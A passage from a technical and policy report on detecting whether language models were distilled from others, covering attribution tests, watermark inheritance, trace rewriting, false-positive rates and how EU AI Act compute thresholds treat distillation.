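They also applied the method to models of unknown lineage. The most persuasive result is for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released as a preview in November 2024 and in final form in March 2025. R1 came out between the two. Compared with the preview, the final model had moved closest to R1 by a clear margin. Reinforcement learning might have made its reasoning more like R1's, but training on R1's text is a plausible explanation, and R1's licence would have allowed it. If QwQ-32B was trained on that text, every model distilled from it also has R1 in its lineage.

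For R1 itself, the method ranked o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top. Because the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and far smaller model, the score reflects everything that DeepSeek changed between the two, including training V3 on web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The ranking therefore supports OpenAI's accusation less than it seems to.

A second test of o1's influence has the same weakness. o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. Rawat and colleagues measured how much of a model's improvement over a reference model on o1's text disappears when plain codes replace these characters. Four students they had trained on o1's summaries and answers scored between 0.057 and 0.073, while R1 scored 0.937. A score about 13 times as high as any known student's suggests that something other than distillation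 contributed. The choice of reference model can also change the score substantially. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.32 against its smaller sibling and 0.83 against GPT-2 XL, a much older model. These results, which Rawat and colleagues call preliminary, add little to the case against DeepSeek.

### What happens without reasoning traces

When Rawat and colleagues repeated the test on the R1 students using only R1's final answers, it never identified R1 as their teacher. Random guessing among ten candidates would have been right about 10% of the time, so the test did worse than chance.

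The likely reason is that a student of R1 learns to begin with long reasoning. R1's responses to the test questions averaged between 3,600 and 5,100 words with the reasoning and fewer than 300 without it. Nothing in the student's training resembles a short answer with no reasoning before it, so the student may predict such an answer no better than its base model does, or worse.

The result is a serious problem for outsiders who want to test for Claude or GPT as a teacher, because they see at most a summary of the reasoning. It also biases the test, since a teacher that hides its reasoning will tend to rank too low, and a model that publishes its reasoning may be wrongly identified as the teacher. This could have happened with GPT-OSS, for which the method ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the likeliest teachers. Taken literally, that ranking would mean that OpenAI had distilled a Chinese model.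 OpenAI's own o1 is a more natural candidate but ranked low, and Rawat and colleagues point out that the test underestimates o1 because its original reasoning is hidden. They also had no suitable reference for GPT-OSS.

Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models' full reasoning and could use it to test a student trained on extracted traces, but nobody else could repeat the test without that reasoning. For a student trained only on summaries and answers, the auditor could use the same kind of text that the student saw. The experiment with R1's answers doesn't show how well this would work, because those students had trained on the full reasoning.

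### Turning a score into a p-value

A ranking of teachers doesn't say how often an innocent model would score as high as the suspect. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, estimate this by training many models whose history they know. They call these shadow models. Their test has four steps:

1. Take 500 questions and collect the teacher's reasoning on each.
2. Fine-tune 50 copies of a base model on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers from elsewhere. Each copy sees a random half of the questions.
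3. Measure how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question.
4. Check whether the suspect looks more like the distilled copies or the independent ones.

For question $i$, let $g_i$ be the suspect's average log probability for the teacher's tokens. The distilled copies have their own average and spread on that question, which define a bell curve $D_i$, and the independent copies define another, $I_i$. The suspect's total score is

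$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{500} \log\frac{D_i(g_i)}{I_i(g_i)}$$

A question adds to the score if the suspect's result is more typical of distilled copies, and subtracts otherwise. On a single question, a randomly chosen distilled model scored higher than a randomly chosen independent one only 67% of the time. Over 500 questions, the small differences added up, and the two groups' scores no longer overlapped.

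The p-value compares the suspect with the independent copies. If there are $M$ of them and $k$ score at least as high as the suspect, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{M+1}$$

With 50 copies and none above the suspect, $p$ is 1/51, or just under 0.02. If the suspect wasn't distilled from the teacher and its developer trained it in the same way as the independent copies, each of the 51 models is equally likely to have the highest score. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flags the suspect only if it scores higher than all 50 copies. Chen and Du's test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the base model for all the other models.

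Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training lowered the suspects' scores, but the test still flagged them at a significance level of about 0.05. The experiment couldn't reach a stricter level because it used only 20 copies of each kind. Reaching 0.001 would take 1,000 independent copies, which is feasible for a model with three billion weights but not for one the size of Kimi K3.

The larger difficulty is that real models not trained on Claude's output may not resemble the independent copies. A developer might have trained its model on R1's traces instead, with permission. That model would have learned to write long reasoning, so it might predict Claude's reasoning much better than copies trained on reference answers do. The p-value would then be misleadingly small. Chen and Du's independent group contains no students of other teachers, so their study doesn't show how often this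 would happen.

The test also assumes that the suspect model's developer trained on the questions being tested. An outsider usually can't know this, but a provider can find likely questions in its logs of the suspicious accounts, and Chen and Du designed the test with such logs in mind. The test could help show that the developer trained on the answers those accounts received, which account records alone can't establish. If Anthropic found that a Qwen model predicted Claude's reasoning unusually well on the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, that would be much stronger evidence than a count of requests.

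### More specialized tests

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, try to find out whether a particular question was in a student's distillation data. They noticed that a student gives the tokens of its answer higher probabilities when the question was in its training set. Their score, Token Probability Deviation, measures how far the probabilities of the answer's first 300 tokens fall short of 1. A low score suggests that the question was in the distillation data.

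The score worked best on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights trained on the s1 dataset, where it ranked a seen question ahead of an unseen one 91.8% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions, it found 47% of the seen ones. On the s1.1 dataset, the ranking accuracy fell to 64.9%. The test doesn't identify the teacher, since many developers use the same public questions. Unusual questions that appear only in a provider's logs would make it more informative, but the developer might still have had another model answer them.

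The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires the student's weights and API access to the candidate teachers. It uses the weights to generate artificial inputs on which the student is very confident, then checks which teacher's outputs best match the student's. It identified teachers much more accurately than earlier methods, but only for image classifiers and image generators. For classifiers, it compares the models' full output probabilities, which a text API doesn't return, so it can't be applied directly to a student of Claude.

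*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, reports that its method found only 27% to 33% of distilled models at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on how many reference models it used. That was still better than existing fingerprinting methods.

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trace the origin of sentences in a student's answers. They compute how probable each sentence is under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. They attribute a sentence to the teacher if the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the original student does. If the teacher and the original student assign it similar probabilities but the distilled student assigns it a higher one, they conclude that distillation strengthened a tendency the student already had. In the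 models they examined, these two kinds made up more than 70% of sentences on average.

This is a good way to study a known distillation, but it can't test an accusation. The method assumes which model was the teacher, and any other reasoning model might also assign the same sentences a higher probability than the original student did.

### Why comparing weights doesn't help

Copying a model's weights and imitating its text leave different evidence. If a company downloads a Llama model, fine-tunes it and releases it under a new name, the new weights remain statistically related to Llama's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that detect this relationship when the auditor has both sets of weights. The tests can't distinguish between one model being a fine-tuned version of the other and both coming from a common ancestor.

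Tests that compare models' weights miss distillation. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text that R1 generated. A comparison of weights should therefore reveal the link to Qwen but not the link to R1, even though R1 is the model's documented teacher.

Other tests use only a model's outputs to check whether it was derived from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a suspect model's similarity to a possible parent with the similarity between unrelated models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied this test to 176 models and found 146 of 160 true parent–child pairs, with one false positive among 2,400 unrelated pairs. No test for distillation has shown comparable accuracy on that many models. But the method treats unusual similarity as a sign of derivation, even though independently developed models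 can also be similar, for example because they had the same teacher.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a related method for testing whether two services run the same model or one derived from it, using token probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspected service. Anthropic could in principle use it to support its charge that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly relayed customers' requests to Claude, although an auditor would have to be among the customers whose requests were relayed. The method also assumes that the provider hasn't adapted its service to evade it.

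### Later training, unlisted teachers and several teachers

Developers rarely release a student straight after distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten of these models had gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without any more of R1's text.

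Their method, SCOUT, needs only text. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they convert words to parts of speech, then count patterns of three to five in a row. They average the counts into a profile for each candidate teacher and discard the 15% of patterns that distinguish the candidates least. Then they measure how far the suspect model's answers are from each profile. They adjust each distance by how far the other candidates usually are from that profile, so that a teacher isn't picked just because its style is very ordinary.

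SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models on each of four sets of prompts, two mathematical and two conversational. Rawat and colleagues' method also got all 12 right on the mathematical prompts, but it got none right on one conversational set and only four on the other. R1's style evidently survived reinforcement learning in these models. But the 12 models descend from only two students, so the 12 correct answers are far from independent. R1 was also always among the candidate teachers, and SCOUT had to choose one of them in this experiment.

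The experiment also exposed a weakness in using an earlier version as a reference. When Jang and colleagues used the R1 student itself as the reference, instead of the Qwen model it was built from, Rawat and colleagues' method found R1 in only three of the 12 on mathematics. Both versions had learned from R1, so comparing them hid its influence. Likewise, if Alibaba trained several Qwen versions in a row on Claude's reasoning, as Anthropic alleges, comparing Qwen 3.7 with 3.6 could conceal most of the evidence.

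Jang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning on another source could also leave the original teacher undetectable by any method they tried. They write that failing to detect a teacher does not show that the developer didn't use it. Accuracy also fell sharply when they added close relatives of the true teacher to the list of candidates. An auditor might therefore be able to tell that a student learned from some Claude model but not which one.

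If the true teacher isn't on the list of candidates, a method that always names a teacher will name the wrong one. Detection thresholds are meant to prevent this, but they depend on which teachers the researchers used to set them. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold without any students of a given teacher, then tested that teacher's students with the teacher removed from the list. Their method wrongly named another model in five of 19 cases. When Jang and colleagues ran the same method on 19 mathematics students, it did so in ten. SCOUT made no such errors on those students or on 19 conversation students. When the teacher was listed, it detected 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. These results are encouraging, but even if all 38 trials were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 8%.

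Students with several teachers are the least studied case. Rawat and colleagues assume that a suspect has at most one teacher among the candidates. They found a signal from a teacher in X-Coder, a programming model whose developers had used R1 and a large Qwen model, among others. But of those two, only R1 was a candidate, so the test couldn't have found both. Jang and colleagues examined Dream-7B, whose training data included answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its style moved closer to both teachers and stayed closer after further training. But the researchers knew both teachers in advance and didn't use SCOUT to discover them.

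It is also unclear what these tests would find if one model wrote the reasoning and another rewrote it. Rawat and colleagues say their method might identify either model, a mixture of the two, or neither.

### Who can run the tests

The table assumes that the suspected teacher is a closed reasoning model.

| Test | Access to the suspect | What else the auditor needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
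| Comparison with an earlier version | Its probabilities for any given text | A version from before the distillation, and the teacher's reasoning | The teacher's owner, if the suspect is open-weight |
| Shadow models | Its token probabilities, or its next token after any given text | Its base model, the training questions and the teacher's reasoning | The teacher's owner, if it has the right logs |
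| SCOUT | Text | Text from every candidate teacher | Anyone who can query the models |
| Token Probability Deviation | Its probabilities for its own answers | A list of suspected training questions | Anyone, if the suspect is open-weight |
| Artificial inputs | Weights | The teacher's API | Nobody yet, for language models |
| Sentence tracing | Its probabilities for any given text | The same from the teacher and the original student | The teacher's owner, if the other models are open-weight |
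| Comparison of weights | Weights | The teacher's weights | The teacher's owner, but only to find copied weights |

The most informative tests are mostly available only to the companies making the accusations. The main exception is SCOUT, which an independent researcher could run today, but its best results come from students of a teacher with visible reasoning. The accused companies could make independent testing much easier by releasing earlier versions of their models, as Alibaba did with QwQ-32B-Preview. They might hesitate if they expected outsiders to use those versions against them.

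### How many accusations would be false

The effect of a 2% false positive rate depends on how many innocent models the auditor tests. Suppose an auditor examines 200 models, of which 10 are students of a certain teacher, with a test that finds every student. The test flags those 10 and also 2% of the other 190, or about four. Nearly three in ten of the flagged models are therefore innocent.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the tested models are students, the test finds a share $t$ of them, and its false positive rate is $a$, the chance that a flagged model really is a student is

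$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}$$

With $\pi = 0.05$, $t = 1$ and $a = 0.02$, this is about 72%. A stricter test isn't necessarily better if it misses most students. With the multimodal test's best figures, 33% detection and 1% false positives, the auditor would flag about three of the 10 students and two models that aren't students.

Testing for several teachers makes the problem worse. If an auditor checks one innocent model against ten possible teachers at 2% each, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

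$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

Repeating this for all 190 innocent models would produce false matches for about 35 of them. In practice the tests would probably tend to err on the same models, so fewer innocent models would be flagged, but some would match several teachers at once. The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of teachers, giving 0.2% for each. Chen and Du's method would then need 500 independent copies for each test instead of 50.

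The same test is far more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the list. If account records point to 20 models and 10 of them really are students, a test that catches every student and has a 2% false positive rate would flag those 10 and, on average, 0.2 of the other 10. But this works only if the account records and the test don't tend to wrongly implicate the same models. A company that queries Claude heavily for benchmarking and also trains on public datasets full of Claude's answers could look guilty on both counts, even if it never trained on anything it got from the API.

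## Watermarks that survive into the student model

Tests based on style or predictability rely on traits that a student picks up incidentally from its teacher, but a model that never trained on the teacher's output can have the same traits. A provider can reduce this problem by planting a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its model's output. The pattern depends on a secret key, so a model that never trained on the marked text would match it only by chance. Researchers developed text watermarks mainly to identify AI-written text, but fine-tuning a student on marked text can also pass the watermark to it.

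### Marking text with a secret key

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that later papers use as a standard comparison. Before the teacher picks each token, a program uses the secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into two parts. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The program then slightly favours one part by adding a fixed amount $\delta$ to the scores of its tokens, which multiplies their odds by $e^{\delta}$.

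With $\delta = 2$, if the teacher would have chosen from the favoured part of the vocabulary 50% of the time, it now does so 88% of the time. If it would have chosen a particular word outside that part 99% of the time, it still chooses that word 93% of the time. The watermark therefore builds up mostly where several words would fit.

Anyone with the key can check a text by recomputing the splits and counting, without running the model. Suppose that $g$ of $T$ tokens fall in the favoured part, whose share of the vocabulary is $p$. Text written without the key should contain about $pT$ favoured tokens, and the test measures the excess in standard deviations:

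$$z = \frac{g - pT}{\sqrt{Tp(1-p)}}$$

For $T = 10{,}000$, $p = 0.5$ and $g = 5{,}200$, the expected count is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so $z = 200/50 = 4$. Chance alone would produce a value that high about three times in 100,000. The same 52% share in a text of 1,000 tokens would give a $z$ of 1.3. A student's watermark is usually much weaker than its teacher's, so testers need a lot of text.

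### Why repeated text is misleading

The formula treats every token as a separate draw, but the same preceding tokens always produce the same split. If a phrase occurs four times, the last three occurrences add no new information. If every combination in the example occurs four times, there are only 2,500 separate draws, the true standard deviation is 100, and $z$ should be 2. Chance would produce a score that high in about one of every 44 tests.

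A watermark test can produce seemingly overwhelming evidence against an innocent model if the model copies from its prompt. To bring out a faint mark, a tester may prompt the suspect with watermarked text, and the suspect may repeat phrases from it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on models that had never trained on watermarked text. A valid test would give such models an average p-value of about 0.5. Through an API, the average was below $10^{-30}$, even though the test counted each combination of a token and its preceding words only once. The average rose to 0.42 when the test also skipped tokens whose preceding words appeared in the prompt.

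### Students that inherit the mark

Sander and colleagues were the first to show that a student can inherit such a watermark through ordinary fine-tuning, without its developer intending it. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) had appeared two months earlier, but it deliberately trained students to produce watermarked text, partly so that open-weight models could watermark their own output.

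In the 2024 experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 watermarked instruction-answer pairs. The researchers mixed these with unwatermarked pairs in different proportions and fine-tuned a first-generation LLaMA model on each mixture. The smallest share of watermarked text they could detect depended on their access to the student model and on whether they had kept the teacher's answers.

| Access to the student | Has the teacher's answers to the student's developer | Share of marked training data | p-value |
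|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | below $10^{-30}$ |
| API only | Yes | 1% | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Weights | No | 5% | below $10^{-5}$ |
| API only | No | 10% | below $10^{-5}$ |

The answers help because the watermark appears in the student's output only after token sequences from its training data, and a tester who has those sequences can prompt the student with them. A provider could take them from its logs of suspicious accounts, as with Chen and Du's test.

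Favouring part of the vocabulary distorts the teacher's choices. A second family of schemes avoids this by changing only the source of randomness. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the teacher gives that token probability $P_v$, it picks the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/P_v}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% and receive the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Their values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the teacher picks the second token. Across many contexts, it still picks the first token 60% of the time. The chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, which someone with the key can recompute and add up.

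*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, which alternates between two keys because a single key would make the teacher always give the same answer to the same prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 2,000 mathematics traces marked with TextSeal, a single-key scheme or Google's SynthID-Text. All three marks passed to the students, which scored between 75% and 80% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on unmarked traces. The p-value for TextSeal was about $10^{-110}$, but the researchers had the student's weights and the exact training traces. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor five months later that detects 8 to 22 percentage points more of the marked 100-token answers, with no measurable delay for the user.

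*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to grading, where the student never sees the teacher's text. The grader's scores favour certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem, and the student learns to prefer them. This mark is still detectable after continued training, though targeted removal weakens it. The method is one of the few that could detect the use of Claude as a grader.

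### Testing through the API alone

The most thorough study of a suspect that outsiders can only query is by Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, also from Meta. Their test compares the provider's real key with 999 decoy keys that it never used for its customers:

1. The tester sends the suspect 1,900 questions and keeps about a million tokens of its answers.
2. The teacher answers 512 other questions under each of the 1,000 keys.
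3. A small unmarked model, the probe, reads each set of answers. For each set, the tester computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make those answers more likely.
4. The tester removes directions common to 43 ordinary models, which reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
5. The tester measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches each key's and ranks the keys.

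The real key's rank gives a p-value by the formula that Chen and Du used, with decoy keys in place of independently trained models. Decoys take far less compute than training those models. Preparing all 1,000 takes about 450 GPU-hours, and testing each suspect then takes less than two GPU-hours, plus the cost of obtaining its answers.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on marked mathematics traces for each of three versions of the watermark. The versions differ in their window, which is the number of preceding tokens that determine the next choice. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students with a window of one token, 66% with two and 45% with three. The 2024 method detected 29%, 12% and 1.3%, respectively. A provider might still prefer a longer window, because short sequences recur more often, and each recurrence forces the same choice.

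Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base scored 87% on GSM8K, yet the test caught only 24% of them with the longest window. This result doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn mathematics, and that a distiller can therefore escape detection only by giving up the benefit of distillation. Several of the smallest models do fit it.

### Where the test fails

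The test also needs a lot of marked data. With a window of three tokens, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces carried the mark, and it detected over 90% of students when 75% did. If a developer combines several teachers' outputs, the marked share could easily fall below that level.

The next table gives the share of student models detected at a 1% false positive rate when the subject or the training changed. The groups range from 10 to 100 students, all built on the same small Qwen model.

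| Condition | Window of one token (%) | Window of three tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the dataset used for distillation | 100 | 83 |
| Other competition mathematics (MATH) | 74 | 38 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 14 | 10 |
| Programming | 5 | 4 |
| General chat | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 100 | 93 |
| Further fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 16 | 4 |
| Further fine-tuning on code and science | 1 | 1 |
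| Light rewriting of the traces before training | 100 | 70 |
| Moderate or heavy rewriting | 0 | 0 |

A tester who guesses the wrong subject will find nothing, so a negative result is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Further fine-tuning is a bigger problem, because commercial developers do it routinely. The good result for reinforcement learning is only partly reassuring, because those runs changed the student's weights roughly 10 to 100 times less than the fine-tuning did. R1's long training could have a much larger effect.

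Chang and colleagues argue that further fine-tuning hides the watermark without removing it from the weights. With access to the weights and the original training traces, the 2024 test still detected at least 95% of the student models in the three-token version, but it did far worse on new questions. According to the paper's appendix, the 95% result shows only that the student memorized those traces, not that the watermark survives more generally.

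Students trained on rewritten traces were more accurate, scoring above 77% on GSM8K compared with 68 to 69% for students trained on the originals. After moderate rewriting, the 2024 test detected at most a quarter of the students at the same 1% rate, even with access to the weights and the original traces.

### Results on innocent models

A model that wasn't trained on the watermarked teacher's outputs should match the real key no better than a decoy. Chang and colleagues checked this on 43 public models at three sampling temperatures, which gave 129 sets of answers. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of the sets. But one key in ten flagged at least 9.9%, and the worst flagged 23 to 26%, depending on the window. If every key had a true false-positive rate of 5%, the worst of 1,000 could still reach about 13.5% by chance.

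The promised error rate is an average over possible keys, but a provider would use one key to test every suspected model. The provider should therefore test its key on many innocent models before accusing anyone. The 129 sets are enough to detect a very bad key, but too few to confirm an error rate of 0.1% for any particular key.

The most relevant models for checking false positives are students trained on unmarked traces from the same teacher, since they share its style. The test flagged none of 50 such students, even at the 5% threshold. Avoiding these false positives is the main advantage of a planted mark over a test of style, which would probably have flagged many of them.

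### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each reasoning trace before the customer receives it. They do this to make the traces less useful for training and to embed a mark that the provider can check.

For the first purpose, they had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite traces from a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model with seven billion weights, keeping the final answer. Another model proposed instructions for the rewriter. The researchers scored each instruction by training three small stand-in students on the result and measuring how much accuracy they lost. The best instruction asked for an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". Changing individual tokens with the help of a stand-in student's gradients worked less well. The students scored as follows on GSM8K:

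| Student | Original traces (%) | Rewritten traces (%) | Final answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

Rewritten traces taught the students only slightly more than bare answers did. Rewriting therefore protects the teacher about as well as hiding its reasoning, while still showing customers something. The rewritten text is hard to read by design, but a judge model rated it 3.83 out of 5, close to the originals' 4.01 and well above the 2.71 for antidistillation sampling, which chooses harmful tokens as the teacher writes. A developer trying to find out why an agent failed would probably still prefer a plain summary.

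The teacher's own accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriter was much larger than the teacher, which isn't an option for a provider protecting its best model. With a rewriter of the teacher's size, the teacher scored 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B student 30.2%, so the method still worked but harmed the student less. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the students perform even worse. Ma and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning and leave other kinds of distillation to future work. Reinforcement learning is the obvious one to test, since Javaheri and colleagues found that it overcomes other defences of this type.

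For the second purpose, the rewriter inserts an arbitrary statement such as "x137 = 666" into 10% of the traces. The provider later prompts the suspect model with the first half of the statement and checks whether it produces the second half. With five queries, this detected the mark in every trial on an eight-billion-parameter student and in 98% of trials on the small Qwen student, but in only 55% on Llama-3.2-3B. With 20 queries, the detection rate on Llama-3.2-3B rose to 99%. The false alarm rate was zero except for one student's base model, where it reached 2% with 20 queries.

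The mark also survived filtering, paraphrasing and a method designed to remove statistical watermarks, all of which reduced the students' accuracy. It did much better than the favoured-vocabulary scheme, but the comparison used only five or 20 answers, far too little text for that scheme, which needs a large sample.

Planting a phrase means honest customers also receive the meaningless statement, and the provider can't reuse it once an accusation makes it public. Anyone who learns the phrase can post it on the web, where innocent developers may collect it. The error rate depends on how easily a model could guess the answer, and 666 is fairly easy to guess.

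### The case for marking and the objections

A provider that plants a watermark knows exactly what to look for and can calculate how often it would appear by chance. If an auditor screened 200 models, 10 of them students, a test with 45% detection and an actual false positive rate of 0.1% would flag four or five students and, on average, only 0.2 of the other models. Tests that rely on natural resemblance can't come close to that precision. Like them, though, a watermark test can't show how the text reached the developer, who may have found it in a public dataset or on the web.

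A watermark also can't help trace models trained on text generated before it was introduced. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced on 14 August that future models would carry a watermark. All the traffic with stated dates in Anthropic's September report, including Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, took place by the end of July. A watermark therefore can't show whether Alibaba trained on those exchanges, and it can't help establish R1's lineage either.

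How much a watermark reduces answer quality depends on the scheme. When Ma and colleagues added the favoured-vocabulary watermark to their teacher model, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% to 71.2%. Schemes that change only the source of randomness reduce quality much less. Sander and colleagues found no perceptible difference in 6,000 comparisons of answers with and without TextSeal. Their marked model wrote 16% more reasoning tokens, which they attribute to chance. But the increase appeared in all five languages they tested, so it is worth investigating further, particularly as customers pay for those tokens. Schemes that change only the source of randomness also make repeated answers to the same prompt less varied.

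Code and exact answers are hard to watermark because they allow little choice of wording. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one correct continuation, and says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. Coding was a main target of the distillation campaigns it described in February. Reasoning traces allow more choice of wording, but Anthropic does not say in either of its explanations of the watermark whether Claude's hidden reasoning carries it.

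### Who marks text, and why

No leading provider appears to have said publicly that it marks text to catch distillation. Anthropic says it marks text to comply with the EU AI Act and doesn't mention distillation. Its method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google already uses in Gemini. Around 190 organizations, including other major developers, have signed the European code of practice on marking AI output. Meta's researchers present TextSeal as protection against distillation, but that is a claim about the method, not an announcement about Meta's products.

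According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, by December 2026 the watermark covered new Claude models and most older ones, including when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six older models may not carry it reliably under some settings.

A watermark introduced to comply with the law could also help detect distillation. In the *Watermark Basins* experiments, the test detected 96% of students of a SynthID-marked teacher, with a three-token window and a 1% false positive rate. Anthropic could run such a test on a new Qwen or Kimi model without telling anyone. But Anthropic's mark carries no information about the user, so it couldn't reveal which account supplied the text.

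### Trust in the key

An outsider needs the key, or at least text generated with it, to repeat the test. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some others. It checks whether Claude processed a piece of text, which is easier than finding a faint trace in another company's model. Sander and colleagues found that running an ordinary watermark detector on a student's output doesn't work well.

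If the provider runs the test itself, outsiders have to trust that it chose the key before it looked at the suspect model. One key always comes first in a ranking of 1,000, so a provider that could pick the key afterwards could report a p-value of 0.001 against any model.

A provider could guard against this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its key on the day it starts watermarking answers. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the key, but would let the provider prove later that it hadn't switched keys. Customers' saved answers could confirm that the provider's model had used that key. Publishing the key itself would let anyone repeat the test, but would also help distillers remove the watermark and let others forge it. It would be better to give the key to an independent auditor, who could choose the questions, test models not trained on the provider's outputs alongside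 the suspected one, and report every result, including the negative ones.

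## Rules and safety arguments that depend on training history

A student model's lineage also matters to people with no stake in whether DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms. The EU, California and New York decide which models need extra safety work largely by how much computing went into training them. Some safety researchers worry more about the kind of training, because they think reinforcement learning is what makes a model pursue goals. Both approaches use a model's own training run to judge what it can do. Distillation makes that judgment less reliable, because some of the student's ability comes from someone else's training run.

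### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes them in any model whose training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total.

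A provider that expects to pass the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

The Commission can still designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as part of the class for its capabilities or impact, which gives the EU a way to deal with an unusually capable student. But the student's compute wouldn't require its provider to report it, so officials would have to notice the model themselves. They might also have few documents to work from if the model is free and open-source, because below the threshold the provider of such a model doesn't have to draw up technical documentation for the authorities. It must still publish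 a summary of the model's training content.

DeepSeek-R1 itself was probably below the threshold for the presumption. Epoch AI's estimate of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is less than half that amount.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up the operations. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Act's recitals list the generation of synthetic data (data made by a model) among the computing to include.

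| Computing | Counts towards $10^{25}$ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the weights | Yes |
| Training the existing weights that the developer started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including answers the developer threw away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
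| Training a reward model | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |

A developer that starts from another company's weights therefore counts all the computing that produced them, while one that starts from another company's text counts only the computing that generated it.

The rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for text from someone else's model. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model on Claude's reasoning, as Anthropic alleges, and sold it in the EU, it would have to count the operations that Anthropic's servers performed to generate that reasoning. Alibaba doesn't know how many weights Claude uses for each token, so it would have to guess. The European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, and expects providers to document their assumptions. Alibaba would then have to document that it had trained on Claude's reasoning, which a company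 that had opened thousands of false accounts would be unlikely to do.

The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public data. That is true of a web crawl, but much less true of a dataset labelled as R1's reasoning. Read literally, the exclusion would also let a developer collect a million traces through an API, post them on a public website and then leave out the compute used to generate them.

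The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run a teacher as a grader. Under the general rule, the grading compute should probably count, since the scores improve the student.

### A worked example

These details matter very little, because generating text takes little compute compared with pretraining. Consider a student with 32 billion weights, the size of several Qwen models, that its developer pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The developer then buys 10 billion tokens from a closed teacher and fine-tunes the student on them once. Suppose that the teacher uses 200 billion weights for each token and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, both figures invented for this example.

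For a large language model with $P$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the Commission gives the approximation

$$C \approx 6PD$$

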